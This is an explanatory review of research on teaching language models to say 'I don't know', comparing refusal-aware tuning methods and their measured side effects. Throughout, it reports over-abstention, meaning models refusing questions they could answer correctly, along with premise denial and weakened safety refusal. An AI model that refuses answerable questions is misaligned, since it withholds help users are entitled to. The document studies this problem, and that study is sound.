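# Side effects of teaching language models the limits of their knowledge

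## Knowledge boundaries, the methods that address them, and what counts as a side effect

A large language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It will usually answer a factual question whether or not its training equipped it to answer correctly. Researchers call an answer a hallucination when it is false or unsupported and the model presents it as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a typical case in which a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for an OpenAI researcher's doctoral dissertation, all of them wrong.

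To reduce invented answers, developers train models to output "I don't know", reward them for declining to answer, alter their internal activity while they run, or add checks and outside facts. Any of these methods can also change behaviour that developers didn't intend to change. A model that invents less may decline questions it would have answered correctly, or deny that a real event happened. Papers in this field use the same words for different things, so judging the size of these side effects requires some care over definitions.

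Papers define hallucination differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Its example of an intrinsic hallucination is DeepSeek-V3 counting two or three Ds in the word DEEPSEEK over ten trials. It also mentions a common alternative definition, text with no grounding in the training data or the prompt, which could include a lucky correct guess. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) narrows the term to confident errors. It treats a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as only a hypothesis, so a model can hallucinate less by hedging, without declining any questions. Below, hallucination means a false or unsupported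 statement that a model gives as fact, which also excludes hedged guesses.

### What a model can and cannot answer

A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer correctly and those it cannot. This differs from the line between questions that have an answer and questions that have none, though the two are easy to confuse. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 questions that no model should answer outright. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or concern facts that have changed since training. Others depend on personal viewpoint, or leave out needed context or what the user intends. One asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram, but omits the dog's weight.

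An answerable question has an answer, whether or not the model knows it. A known question is one that the model answers correctly when required to answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science that lets models abstain, shows why the two need separate names. With the correct option on the list, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained on about 6% of responses, the Claude models on 36.1% to 48.5%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63.0%. All of those questions were answerable, but the abstention rates don't show how many were known. A model that abstains 63% of the time may be avoiding mostly wrong answers or withholding mostly right ones. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised abstention in all eight models, but the increases were small compared with the differences between models, so much of the abstaining probably reflects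 a general readiness to decline.

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024), a survey that appeared at the ACL computational linguistics conference in 2025, gives a more formal scheme. It represents a piece of knowledge $k$ by the set $Q_k$ of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. Testers can try only a subset of these pairs, $\hat{Q}_k$. A model $\theta$ passes on a pair if the probability it assigns to the correct answer, $P_\theta(a \mid q)$, exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The survey uses these definitions to distinguish four types of knowledge and sorts methods by the type they address.

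| Type of knowledge | Condition | Methods the survey assigns to it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | The model passes on every phrasing in $\hat{Q}_k$ | None |
| Prompt-sensitive known | Some phrasing in $Q_k$ passes, but at least one in $\hat{Q}_k$ fails | Better instructions and examples in the prompt; prompts for step-by-step reasoning; self-refinement and debate; decoding for factuality |
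| Model-specific unknown | No phrasing passes, though people know the answer | Retrieval of outside documents; editing of stored facts; fine-tuning on new knowledge |
| Model-agnostic unknown | $Q_k$ is empty, because nobody knows | Refusal; clarifying questions |

Decoding for factuality changes how the model picks its words. The survey includes steering in this category. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs, to push its behaviour in a particular direction.

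Li and colleagues distinguish an outward boundary, which covers what a model gets right on every phrasing tried, from a wider parametric boundary, which covers what at least one phrasing can elicit. Known questions, as defined above, are closer to the outward boundary. A developer who marks a fact as unknown because the model failed on one wording may be mislabeling something it would have gotten right on another.

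The survey's placement of refusal also doesn't quite match practice. It assigns refusal to questions that nobody can answer, but a standard way to teach it is refusal-aware tuning, where developers take the questions a particular model got wrong, replace its answers with "I don't know", and fine-tune on the result. Many of those questions have answers. Li and colleagues themselves criticize existing refusal strategies for not distinguishing the two kinds of unknown, so that users get refusals to questions whose answers a document search might have found.

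### Declining, refusing and denying

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research, use "abstention" for any refusal to answer. Their rule has a system abstain on input $x$ with draft answer $y$ if

$$a(x) < \theta_a \quad \text{or} \quad c(x,y) < \theta_c \quad \text{or} \quad h(x,y) < \theta_h,$$

where $a$ scores whether the question can be answered, $c$ the model's confidence in its draft, and $h$ how well the exchange fits human values. (They also apply $h$ to the input alone.) Each $\theta$ is a threshold that the designer picks. The rule is convenient for building a system, but it merges declines that have quite different grounds.

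More recent papers distinguish refusals due to missing knowledge from refusals due to safety. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) treat the two as separate behaviours with similar wording, and find that their mechanisms inside models overlap but can be told apart. Below, "abstention" means only declining for lack of a reliable answer ("I don't know"), and "safety refusal" means declining because the request looks harmful ("I won't").

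*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how different the results of steering a model towards refusal or abstention can be. One trivia question asks who famously had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony; the answer is Cleopatra. When steered towards safety refusal, Gemma 3 declined to answer, saying the request was sexually suggestive. When steered towards the internal pattern typical of unanswerable questions, Llama 3.1 replied that there was no record of any such figure.

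Llama's reply is a premise denial, an unsupported claim that something named in the question does not exist or did not happen. Lim and colleagues count rejecting an invalid premise as a form of abstention, which is reasonable, but the premise here was true. The denial is therefore a false statement given as fact, so a method meant to prevent hallucinations has produced one. A test that counts only attempted answers could record the denial as caution.

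### The side effects on record

Li and colleagues list two unintended side effects, over-refusal and unnecessary cost. Over-refusal means that a model declines to answer too often, even when a question is valid and inside its knowledge boundary. They cite work in which asking a model to check itself made it too cautious, and other work that traces the problem to conflicts in the training data. Unnecessary cost arises when a system asks for clarification, retrieves documents or corrects itself without needing to. Clarifying questions add a round of conversation, and retrieval can bring in noise when the model already had the fact.

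Later work has made the list longer. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, measured premise denial across methods designed to catch false assumptions in questions. In almost every setting, methods that caught more false assumptions also rejected more true ones. The paper traces this to the fact-checking step. On a set of questions about cancer, Qwen2.5-7B, given all the available source passages, rejected 100 of 100 false assumptions but accepted only 8 of 116 true ones, which is hardly better than rejecting everything. Checking premises can work if the checker is good enough. On simpler questions built from a database, Gemini 3 Flash with web search caught 281 of 300 false assumptions and accepted 229 of 300 true ones.

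The damage to ordinary use depends on how often people ask questions with false assumptions. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found that about 13 contained false assumptions. With results weighted to that share, asking the model directly, without a premise check, performed best. The sample is small, and the researchers acknowledge that the share may be higher in medicine or law, where people often lack background knowledge.

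Other side effects involve behaviour further from what the training targets. Lim and colleagues report that suppressing abstention can also weaken safety refusal. Yona and colleagues warn that tuning a model to decline questions about obscure facts often makes it evasive about common ones, or less helpful with reasoning, coding and creative work. They give this as a reason to test for such effects, but report no measurements of their own.

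### Right, wrong or declined

When a question has a single correct answer, a model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or decline to answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's ranking of these outcomes, which puts correct answers first, declining second, and wrong answers last. Coverage is the share of questions the model attempts.

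Two models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates if one declines to answer more often. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI reports that o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and declined 52%. The two-point gap in accuracy doesn't measure how many right answers the newer model withheld out of caution, because the models differ in what they know and the figures don't show how the newer one would have answered the questions it declined.

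Over-abstention, which many papers call over-refusal, is abstaining on a question the model would have answered correctly. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) described the idea early under the name "over-conservativeness". It compares a model's responses before and after training to find questions the model should originally have been able to answer but now refuses. Wen and colleagues use the same name for a looser measure, the share of questions the model declines among all those a human has marked as ones to answer, including questions it would have got wrong.

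To illustrate the difference, suppose a model faces 100 answerable questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, a 60% chance on each of another 30, and a 20% chance on each of the remaining 30. The table gives the expected results of four policies.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Decline the 20% questions | 54 | 16 | 30 | 6 |
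| Decline the 20% and 60% questions | 36 | 4 | 60 | 24 |
| Decline 30 questions at random | 42 | 28 | 30 | 18 |

If the model declines the 20% questions, the looser measure is 30%, because the model declines 30 of the 100 questions that have answers. Of those 30 declines, 24 prevent errors and 6 withhold correct answers. Over-abstention in the strict sense is therefore 10%, or 6 of the 60 questions the model would have answered correctly.

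### The price of caution, and damage

Even the sensible policy loses six right answers. A policy based only on each question's chance of success cannot separate the six 20% questions the model would get right from the 24 it would get wrong, so abstaining on them loses the right answers too. Likewise, abstaining on the 60% questions would remove 12 wrong answers but also 18 right ones. How many right answers a model should give up to avoid errors depends on how bad an error is compared with a missing answer. Rewards in training use the same comparison to set the point at which a model abstains.

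Declining 30 questions at random loses 18 right answers, whereas a well-informed choice of 30 would lose only six. The share of wrong answers among the questions attempted stays at 40%. The 12 extra losses count as damage because a well-informed choice would have avoided them. The figure depends somewhat on what is held fixed. If the goal were only to match the random policy's 28 errors, a well-informed policy could decline 15 of the questions the model gets right 20% of the time. That would lose three right answers, which puts the damage at 15.

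Real methods fall between the informed and the random policy. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple check on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of right answers fell from 71% to 61%, and the reported scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% while declines rose from about 1% to 30%. Declining that many questions at random would have lowered accuracy by about 21 points, so the check lost about half as many right answers as random declining would have. The tradeoff was better for GPT-5, whose accuracy fell by 7 points while its error rate fell by about 30. These totals don't show whether a better check could have removed as many errors while losing fewer right answers.

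How many right answers a model must withhold to reduce its errors depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues call this discrimination and contrast it with calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. The model in the invented example is perfectly calibrated and still loses right answers. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one (ties count half). It is 0.825 in the example, towards the top of the 0.70 to 0.85 range that Yona and colleagues found in the literature for realistic factual questions. In their simulation, a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71 had to discard 52% of its right answers to bring errors down to 5%. At 0.85 the loss was still around 28%, and it became negligible only from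 about 0.95. The simulated data were shaped to resemble one published calibration curve, so these percentages are not forecasts for any particular product.

The number of correct answers lost when a model abstains is therefore not fixed. Some researchers think models encode more about the truth of their answers than current methods can extract. If they are right, better probes of a model's internal state would make some of this loss avoidable. Yona and colleagues doubt this for obscure facts, because existing probes generalize poorly to new data. They would rather have the model give the 30 answers it is 60% confident in, with a hedge that reflects that confidence. This keeps the 18 correct answers but leaves the user to treat all 30 as uncertain. It helps only if the hedges match the model's real confidence, and they report that current models are poor at this.

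Damage also includes changes in behaviour unrelated to choosing which factual questions to answer, such as writing worse code or complying more readily with harmful requests. Counting right and wrong answers to factual questions does not reveal these changes. They are also hard to attribute to abstention training, because any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat. Comparing the model with a control, a copy of the original that went through the same training without the abstention data or reward, shows whether abstention training is the cause. If the control also writes worse code, the "I don't know" examples did not cause the decline.

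## Training on "I don't know" examples and the loss of correct answers

Refusal-aware tuning trains a model to say "I don't know" in response to questions it has answered incorrectly. The model then declines most of the questions it would have got wrong, but also many it would have got right. Some of the explanations researchers have offered for this loss of correct answers are better supported than others.

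### The recipe

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) attributes much hallucination to ordinary fine-tuning. A model learns nearly all of its facts during pre-training on a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on question-answer pairs to teach it how to respond. Every pair contains an answer, even when the model never learned the relevant fact, so the model gets no practice at declining to answer.

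In their fix, the researchers first have the model answer every training question once. Questions whose replies match the reference answer go into a "certain" set, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set. The researchers then rewrite the examples to reflect this split and fine-tune the model on them as usual, adjusting its weights to make the target text more probable.

R-Tuning has two versions. The main one keeps the correct answer in every training example and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. A model trained this way still gives its best guess along with the flag, so the user needn't lose any right answers. The other version replaces the answers to uncertain questions with an admission of ignorance. Later papers that test "R-Tuning" tend to use this second version, including *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), which applies it to models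 that answer from retrieved documents.

The original evaluation could not have revealed a loss of correct answers. For models that either answer or decline, Zhang and colleagues computed accuracy only over the questions the model answered, so a model that answered a single question correctly and declined the rest would score 100%. They also tested questions with no valid answer. On FalseQA, whose questions contradict common sense, the tuned LLaMA-7B declined 96.6% of questions, compared with 18.4% for a conventionally tuned copy. That is a large improvement, but the test doesn't measure how often the model declined questions whose answers it knew.

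### Counting the known questions that a model declines

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), Cheng, Sun and colleagues asked Llama-2-7b-chat each question from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, ten times. They treated a question as known only if all ten replies were correct. For every other training question, including those the model got right nine times out of ten, they set the target reply to a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the scope of the model's knowledge.

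On the TriviaQA test set, 45.05% of questions met the ten-out-of-ten standard, and after fine-tuning the model answered 28.57% correctly. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries not used in the training, the two figures were 24.65% and 15.93%. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites these differences as drops in accuracy.

That description is a bit off, because the starting figures are the share of questions the model got right every time rather than its accuracy, whereas the later figures come from a single reply per question. Zhu and colleagues measured the same model's ordinary accuracy at 54.0% on TriviaQA and 29.3% on Natural Questions. The two papers' set-ups differ somewhat, but the real drops were probably closer to 25 and 13 points than to the 16 and 9 implied by the citation.

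Over-abstention can also be measured more directly by counting the known questions that the tuned model declined. These made up 19.24% of the TriviaQA test set, or about 43% of the questions that met the ten-out-of-ten standard. The benefit was that the model also declined 84% of the unknown questions and gave wrong answers to only 6% of the test set.

The strict labelling rule accounts for some of the lost correct answers because it trains the model to decline questions it nearly always gets right. Cheng and colleagues varied the rule and found that a stricter standard produced more "I don't know" labels, more declining and fewer correct answers. But the rule can't explain the 19.24%, because all of those questions met its standard. The model had learned from training examples to decline other questions, and it wrongly declined these too.

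The loss of correct answers depends heavily on which model's failures the labels record. The same Llama model, trained on labels built from the failures of a different model, Baichuan2-7B, saw its correct answers fall to 8.85% and wrongly declined 36.37% of the test set. Baichuan's data also contained more "I don't know" labels, so this test can't separate the effect of mismatched labels from the effect of having too many "I don't know" labels. A larger model wrongly declined fewer questions. Llama-2-70b-chat, trained on its own failures, wrongly declined 10.78%, even though it knew more of the answers and so had more questions it could wrongly decline.

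Preference training also recovered many of the correct answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers train a model to favour one of two replies to the same question. For known questions, Cheng and colleagues made the correct answer the favoured reply and "I don't know" the rejected one, and for unknown questions they did the reverse. The resulting model answered 39.30% of TriviaQA questions correctly instead of 28.57%, but it correctly declined fewer unknown questions (38.59% of the test set instead of 46.19%).

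### Near-identical questions with opposite labels

Zhu and colleagues propose two reasons why a model would decline questions it wasn't trained to decline, both involving faulty training labels.

One problem is called static conflict. Suppose a model knows the capital of one small country but not that of its neighbour. The two questions may produce almost the same internal activity, yet the training data pair one with an answer and the other with "I don't know". To fit both examples, the model has to detect a difference that its internal activity barely reflects. If it can't, it will tend to treat the two questions alike.

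To measure this, the researchers take the model's last-layer representation $r$ of each question. For every question labelled "I don't know", they look for the most similar question among those that kept their answers. The conflict rate is the share of "I don't know" questions for which that similarity exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{conflict rate} = \frac{|\{u \in U : s(u) > \tau\}|}{|U|}, \qquad s(u) = \max_{k \in K} \cos(r_u, r_k)$$

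$U$ is the set of relabelled questions, $K$ is the set of questions that kept their answers, $s(u)$ is the similarity between question $u$ and its closest match in $K$, and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. Even with $\tau$ at 0.97, the researchers found considerable conflict across models and datasets.

Conflicting labels alone would make a model erratic but not over-cautious. The over-caution probably arises partly because "I don't know" is always the same string, while each correct answer is different, so "I don't know" is the easiest reply to learn where labels are mixed. The ratio of examples would add to this, since Zhu and colleagues trained on four "I don't know" examples for every example that kept its answer.

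They also argue on theoretical grounds that the conflicts arise because a tiny change in the representation can flip a reply from right to wrong, whereas the model's certainty changes smoothly. But the probability of the right answer changes smoothly too. Only the top-ranked word, or the label when a score crosses the cut-off, changes abruptly. Sorting questions by certainty as well as by correctness, as they suggest, should still move the two groups further apart, and the measured conflict rate did fall when they tried it.

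### Questions that become known during training

Zhu and colleagues also propose a second cause, dynamic conflict, which arises because fine-tuning changes which questions a model gets right. Before training starts, a developer sorts the questions by whether the model can answer them. If the model becomes able to answer a failed question partway through training, the example keeps its "I don't know" label and then trains the model to decline a question it can answer.

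To see how common this is, the researchers ran what they call rehearsal training. They briefly fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered well, then retested it on all the others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, correctness scores improved for 69% of the 5,175 questions that had started below 0.5.

The paper's appendix reports lower figures for TriviaQA. Of 42,457 initially weak questions, about 12% improved after rehearsal on up to 3,000 examples, and 22.5% after rehearsal on 8,000. The peak learning rate in rehearsal was an eighth of the one used in the actual tuning, so the full training may shift more questions. Still, if dynamic conflict were the main cause of over-abstention, it would probably not be so much rarer on this kind of open-ended question, where the losses are largest.

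The 69% is also weaker evidence than it looks. "Improved" means any rise in the score, so a question that goes from 0.10 to 0.12 counts even though the model still doesn't know the answer. The score for a multiple-choice question is the probability the model gives the right option, which almost any training will change slightly. On TriviaQA, the score is the share of ten sampled replies that are correct, so small shifts often leave it unchanged. Of the 8,867 MMLU questions that did not start out weak, only about 13% improved. That pattern would also appear if rehearsal had made the model less sure of everything, which would raise low scores and lower high ones.

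### What happened when the conflicts were removed

One test is to remove the conflicting examples and see whether the model gives the right answers again. Zhu and colleagues' method, CRaFT, removes them in two steps. It first discards the questions that the model got wrong but whose scores rose during rehearsal. From the remaining questions, it then keeps the known ones on which the model was most certain and the unknown ones on which it was least certain, and relabels the unknown ones "I don't know".

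The table gives their results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct as percentages of all questions. "Plain method" means sorting by correctness alone, and the control model's training included no "I don't know" examples. The declined columns show the percentage left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| Model | MMLU right | MMLU wrong | MMLU declined | Natural Questions right | Natural Questions wrong | Natural Questions declined |
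|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 | 40.3 | 59.7 | 0.0 |
| Original, told it may decline | 50.0 | 17.0 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 38.6 | 30.3 |
| Control | 69.5 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 48.5 | 30.5 |
| Plain method | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 25.6 | 57.2 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 19.0 | 27.5 | 53.5 |

CRaFT is meant to correct over-abstention, but on MMLU it lowers right answers from the plain method's 63.9% to 53.3%, while cutting errors by more than half. The paper counts this as an improvement because its combined measure, the Truthful Helpfulness Score, rises when errors fall. Across two models and four question sets, CRaFT gave fewer right answers than the plain method in seven of eight comparisons. The exception is LLaMA3 on Natural Questions, where right answers rose by 1.8 points and wrong ones by 1.9.

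CRaFT declined 37% of the MMLU questions and lost 13.5 points of right answers. Declining that many at random would have lost about 25 points, and a perfect choice would have lost 4, so its selection was far better than chance. A developer who cares much more about errors than about missing answers would reasonably prefer CRaFT. But it lost many more right answers for each additional error it removed. Going from the original model to the plain method removed 11.5 points of wrong answers and lost 2.9 points of right ones. Going from the plain method to CRaFT removed another 12.0 points of wrong answers and lost another 10.6 points of right ones.

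In versions of CRaFT with only one of the two filters, discarding the questions that improved during rehearsal lowered the share of right answers in all eight comparisons. If those examples had been teaching the models to decline questions they could answer, removing them should have raised it. I think the best explanation of the ablation is simpler than the conflict account. Without the improving questions, the remaining "I don't know" examples would be a purer sample of what the model can't do, and would teach declining more effectively.

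By contrast, filtering by certainty alone raised both correct answers and errors on the four open-ended comparisons and lowered both on the four multiple-choice comparisons. In each case, the filter mostly changed how readily the model answered.

### How much of the loss comes from the "I don't know" examples

On Natural Questions, the plain method cut LLaMA3's right answers from 40.3% to 17.2%, a loss of 23.1 points. The control model, which Zhu and colleagues trained on randomly chosen TriviaQA questions with their correct answers, still got only 21.0% right. At first sight, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 19.3 points of the loss and the "I don't know" examples for only 3.8.

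The control's other replies complicate this. It answered 48.5% of the questions wrongly, and another 30.5% of its replies were neither right nor wrong, even though it never saw an "I don't know" example in training. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers trained the control on a plain question prompt but tested it with one that told it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Their scoring program first checks for refusal phrases and marks every other reply right or wrong, so the 30.5% must be replies that contained such a phrase.

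A fairer starting point is therefore the original model with the same test prompt, which got 31.1% right, 38.6% wrong and declined 30.3%. The 23.1 points then split into three parts:

- 9.2 points went when the prompt gave the original model permission to decline.
- 10.1 points went with ordinary fine-tuning. The control declined about as often as the original model did on this prompt, but about ten points of its replies had moved from right to wrong.
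- 3.8 points went with the "I don't know" examples, which also removed 22.9 points of wrong answers.

Even this split is uncertain, because the control was trained on a different mix of examples. It learned from 10,000 real answers, many of them to questions it couldn't answer beforehand. The plain method's training set had only about 2,000 real answers, and the rest were "I don't know". Ordinary fine-tuning may not have harmed the plain method's model in the same way as the control. If it did none of that harm, the "I don't know" examples would have caused the whole drop from 31.1% to 17.2%, or 13.9 points, so their share lies somewhere between 3.8 and 13.9 points.

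*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from an overlapping team, provides a cleaner comparison. The team used LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. With LLaMA2-7B on Natural Questions, the original model got 28.9% right. The control answered every question and got 23.2% right, and the plain method got 22.6%, so nearly all of the loss occurred without any "I don't know" data. After the plain method, LLaMA3 didn't decline any of the Natural Questions, but its right answers still fell from 40.3% to 25.1%, so over-abstention can't explain that drop.

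On MMLU, however, which resembles the training data, the control in the table above did better than the original model, with 69.5% of answers right. The plain method lost 5.6 points of right answers relative to the control, about twice the 2.9 points it lost relative to the original model. Leaving out the control can therefore make abstention training look worse than it is on unfamiliar questions and better than it is on familiar ones.

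The same table shows that prompting can lose more correct answers than training does. Telling the original model that it may decline lowered its correct answers on MMLU by 16.8 points, far more than the plain method did, though it also removed somewhat more errors.

### Choosing examples by their effect on the weights

GRAIT, the method the 2025 paper is named after, picks training examples by their gradients. An example's gradient describes how to change each of the model's weights to make the target reply more or less likely. If two examples' gradients point the same way, training the model on one also teaches it the other.

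Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of question $x$ with the target "I don't know". Let $\bar g_U$ be the average of such gradients over the unknown questions and $\bar g_K$ the average over the known ones, as if they too carried that target. GRAIT computes two scores:

$$I_{\text{ref}}(x) = g(x)\cdot \bar g_U, \qquad I_{\text{sta}}(x) = g(x)\cdot(\bar g_U - \bar g_K)$$

A high $I_{\text{ref}}$ means that training on $x$ helps the model decline unknown questions in general, and GRAIT keeps the unknown questions with the highest $I_{\text{ref}}$. A high $I_{\text{sta}}$ means that training on $x$ does this without also pushing the model to decline known questions. During training, GRAIT gives each kept example a weight that grows exponentially with its $I_{\text{sta}}$.

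The best result came from LLaMA2-7B on ARC-c, a set of school science questions that the training did not include. Wrong answers fell from 46.0% to 26.5%, while right answers rose slightly, from 53.9% to 55.2%. On MMLU, the same model's right answers fell by about two percentage points and its errors fell by nearly half. LLaMA3's errors on MMLU fell from 33.1% to 6.9%, but its right answers also fell, from 66.8% to 50.4%, below even CRaFT's figure.

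Removing the weighting step, which is meant to reduce over-abstention, only lowered LLaMA3's share of right answers on MMLU from 50.4% to 49.6%. The choice of which known questions to keep mattered far more. GRAIT keeps the ones the model answers most reliably. When they were chosen at random instead, right answers on MMLU rose to 61.4% and wrong ones to 20.5%. With the least reliable known questions, they rose to 64.0% and 25.3%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to static conflict, since known questions that the model answers less reliably resemble unknown ones. The model may also learn to answer only easy questions because those are the only ones it sees answered in training.

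GRAIT concludes that developers can reduce over-abstention, in which a model declines questions it could answer, but not eliminate it. In its tests, the training examples that did most to make a model decline unknown questions also tended to make it decline known ones, with a strong correlation of 0.886 between the two effects.

### Dropping the borderline cases

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, suspect that the loss of correct answers comes from mislabeled training questions. A model may guess right by luck, or know the answer but get the format wrong, so sorting questions by whether the model answered correctly can label an unknown answer as known, or the reverse. Their method, GeoDe, uses the model's internal state to find questions that are likely to be mislabeled.

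They first train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ and predicts whether it will answer correctly. The probe amounts to a flat boundary through the space of hidden states, with predicted successes on one side and predicted failures on the other. The distance of a question from the boundary,

$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{|\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b|}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert_2},$$

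serves as a measure of confidence, where $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the probe's learned weights and offset. GeoDe keeps the quarter of the questions that lie farthest from the boundary and drops the rest. Close to the boundary the probe is nearly useless, with an AUROC below 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

An and colleagues score models by combining two F1 measures, one for how well a model answers known questions and one for how well it declines unknown ones. GeoDe moderately improved on the plain method, raising Llama3-8B's combined score from 74.4 to 77.1 on TriviaQA and from 58.7 to 64.0 on Natural Questions. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, training on only the questions nearest the boundary, supposedly the noisiest ones, still scored 73.2, against 77.6 for the farthest. A much simpler filter, which kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, reached 76.2.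 Mislabelled borderline questions do some harm, but these models learn most of what they learn about abstaining even when those questions are left in.

The paper gives raw rates for a test in which the model also received a passage containing the answer. The effect of dropping the borderline questions depended on where the probe read the model's hidden state. When it read the state just before the reply, dropping them cut right answers from 67.3% to 51.5% and wrong ones only from 13.0% to 9.2%. When it read the state after the reply, dropping them improved both rates slightly, from 54.8% to 55.8% right and from 11.9% to 9.2% wrong. The original model got 71.2% right and 28.8% wrong.

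An and colleagues fixed the training set at 20,000 examples and varied the share that kept their answers. As that share rose, correct answers and hallucinations both increased. The ratio of answers to "I don't know" examples therefore controls how often a model abstains, and any comparison between methods that lets the ratio vary, or sets it at one to four as Zhu and colleagues did, reflects the ratio as much as the method. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of training inherently risks over-abstention and leave the problem open.

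### Making the threshold adjustable

If the balance of examples fixes how cautious a model is, a developer who wants a different level of caution has to retrain it. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by adding two special markers to the model's vocabulary. In training, a "refuse" marker precedes every refusal and a "respond" marker precedes every answer. The trained model assigns a probability to the refuse marker at the start of each reply, and the system emits that marker if the probability exceeds a threshold $T$ set by the developer. Raising $T$ gives fewer refusals, and the developer can change it without retraining the model.

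They tested this on CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply answer. These include incomplete questions, questions with no settled answer, and unsafe requests, so refusals on CoCoNot include both abstention and safety refusal. It also has 379 questions that resemble these requests but deserve an answer, and refusals on those directly show over-caution.

| Training data for Llama-3 8B | Look-alike questions refused |
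|---|---|
| Ordinary chat data only | 1.3% |
| With refusal examples | 31.8% |
| With refusal examples and markers | 32.9% |
| With refusal examples and answered look-alikes | 18.2% |
| With refusal examples, answered look-alikes and markers | 13.3% |

The markers alone did not reduce over-refusal. Adding about 1,000 look-alike questions with answers to the roughly 10,000 refusal examples did, and the markers then helped a little more. Jain and colleagues thus add correctly labeled questions near the boundary, whereas CRaFT and GeoDe remove such questions from the training set. The approaches may differ because of how sure a developer can be of the label. A person can check whether a look-alike question deserves an answer, but nobody can tell from a question's wording whether a particular model knows the answer.

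In a second experiment, refusal training on a single topic spread to largely unrelated trivia questions. The researchers built about 2,000 examples of refusals to questions about events too recent for the model to know about or questions with an unclear date. Training on these raised the refusal rate on TriviaQA from about 0% to about 15%. As few as 200 examples produced a visible rise. Adding an equal number of answered questions about dated events within the model's training period prevented the spread.

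Adjusting the threshold can only trade one kind of mistake for another. With a single refuse marker, a threshold of 0.1 caught more of the requests that deserved refusal but raised the refusal rate on look-alikes to 22.8%. Separate markers for each type of refusal were more precise. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 for only the two types the model missed most often raised the refusal rates for those types by about 5 and 8 points and left the rate on look-alikes at 11.9%.

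### Errors that look like knowledge from the inside

All of these methods assume that a model's failures share something it can learn to recognize. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that many failures don't. A model with no information about an obscure person may produce a plausible city when asked to complete a sentence about where that person was born. A model may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because it has learned a strong link between the two. This answer is wrong, but the model produces it from real knowledge about Obama, much as it would produce a correct answer.

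The researchers separated these cases by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They called an error an associated hallucination if blocking changed the model's output more than it did for the average correct answer, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Of 12,293 prompts to LLaMA-3-8B, 3,506 produced correct answers, 1,406 produced associated hallucinations and 7,381 produced unassociated ones. The best probe of the model's internal state distinguished unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for associated hallucinations was only 0.69.

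They then ran refusal-aware tuning on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, relabelled as refusals, and 1,000 correct answers, left unchanged. On new prompts, the model refused 82% of the unassociated hallucinations, 28% of the associated ones, and 29.5% of the prompts it had originally answered correctly. So when the model had real knowledge of the subject, it was no more likely to refuse a question it had got wrong than one it had got right.

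Even after training directly on associated hallucinations, the model refused only 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones. The test used short factual completions and 200 prompts of each kind, so the exact rates may not carry over to conversation. But the result fits the static conflict that Zhu and colleagues described, and it suggests that there is a limit to how much better filtering can help. CRaFT mainly selects failed questions on which the model was uncertain, and GeoDe keeps those that a probe places far from the boundary. Both probably leave confident errors out of the "I don't know" examples, and Cheang's results suggest that putting them back would teach the model little.

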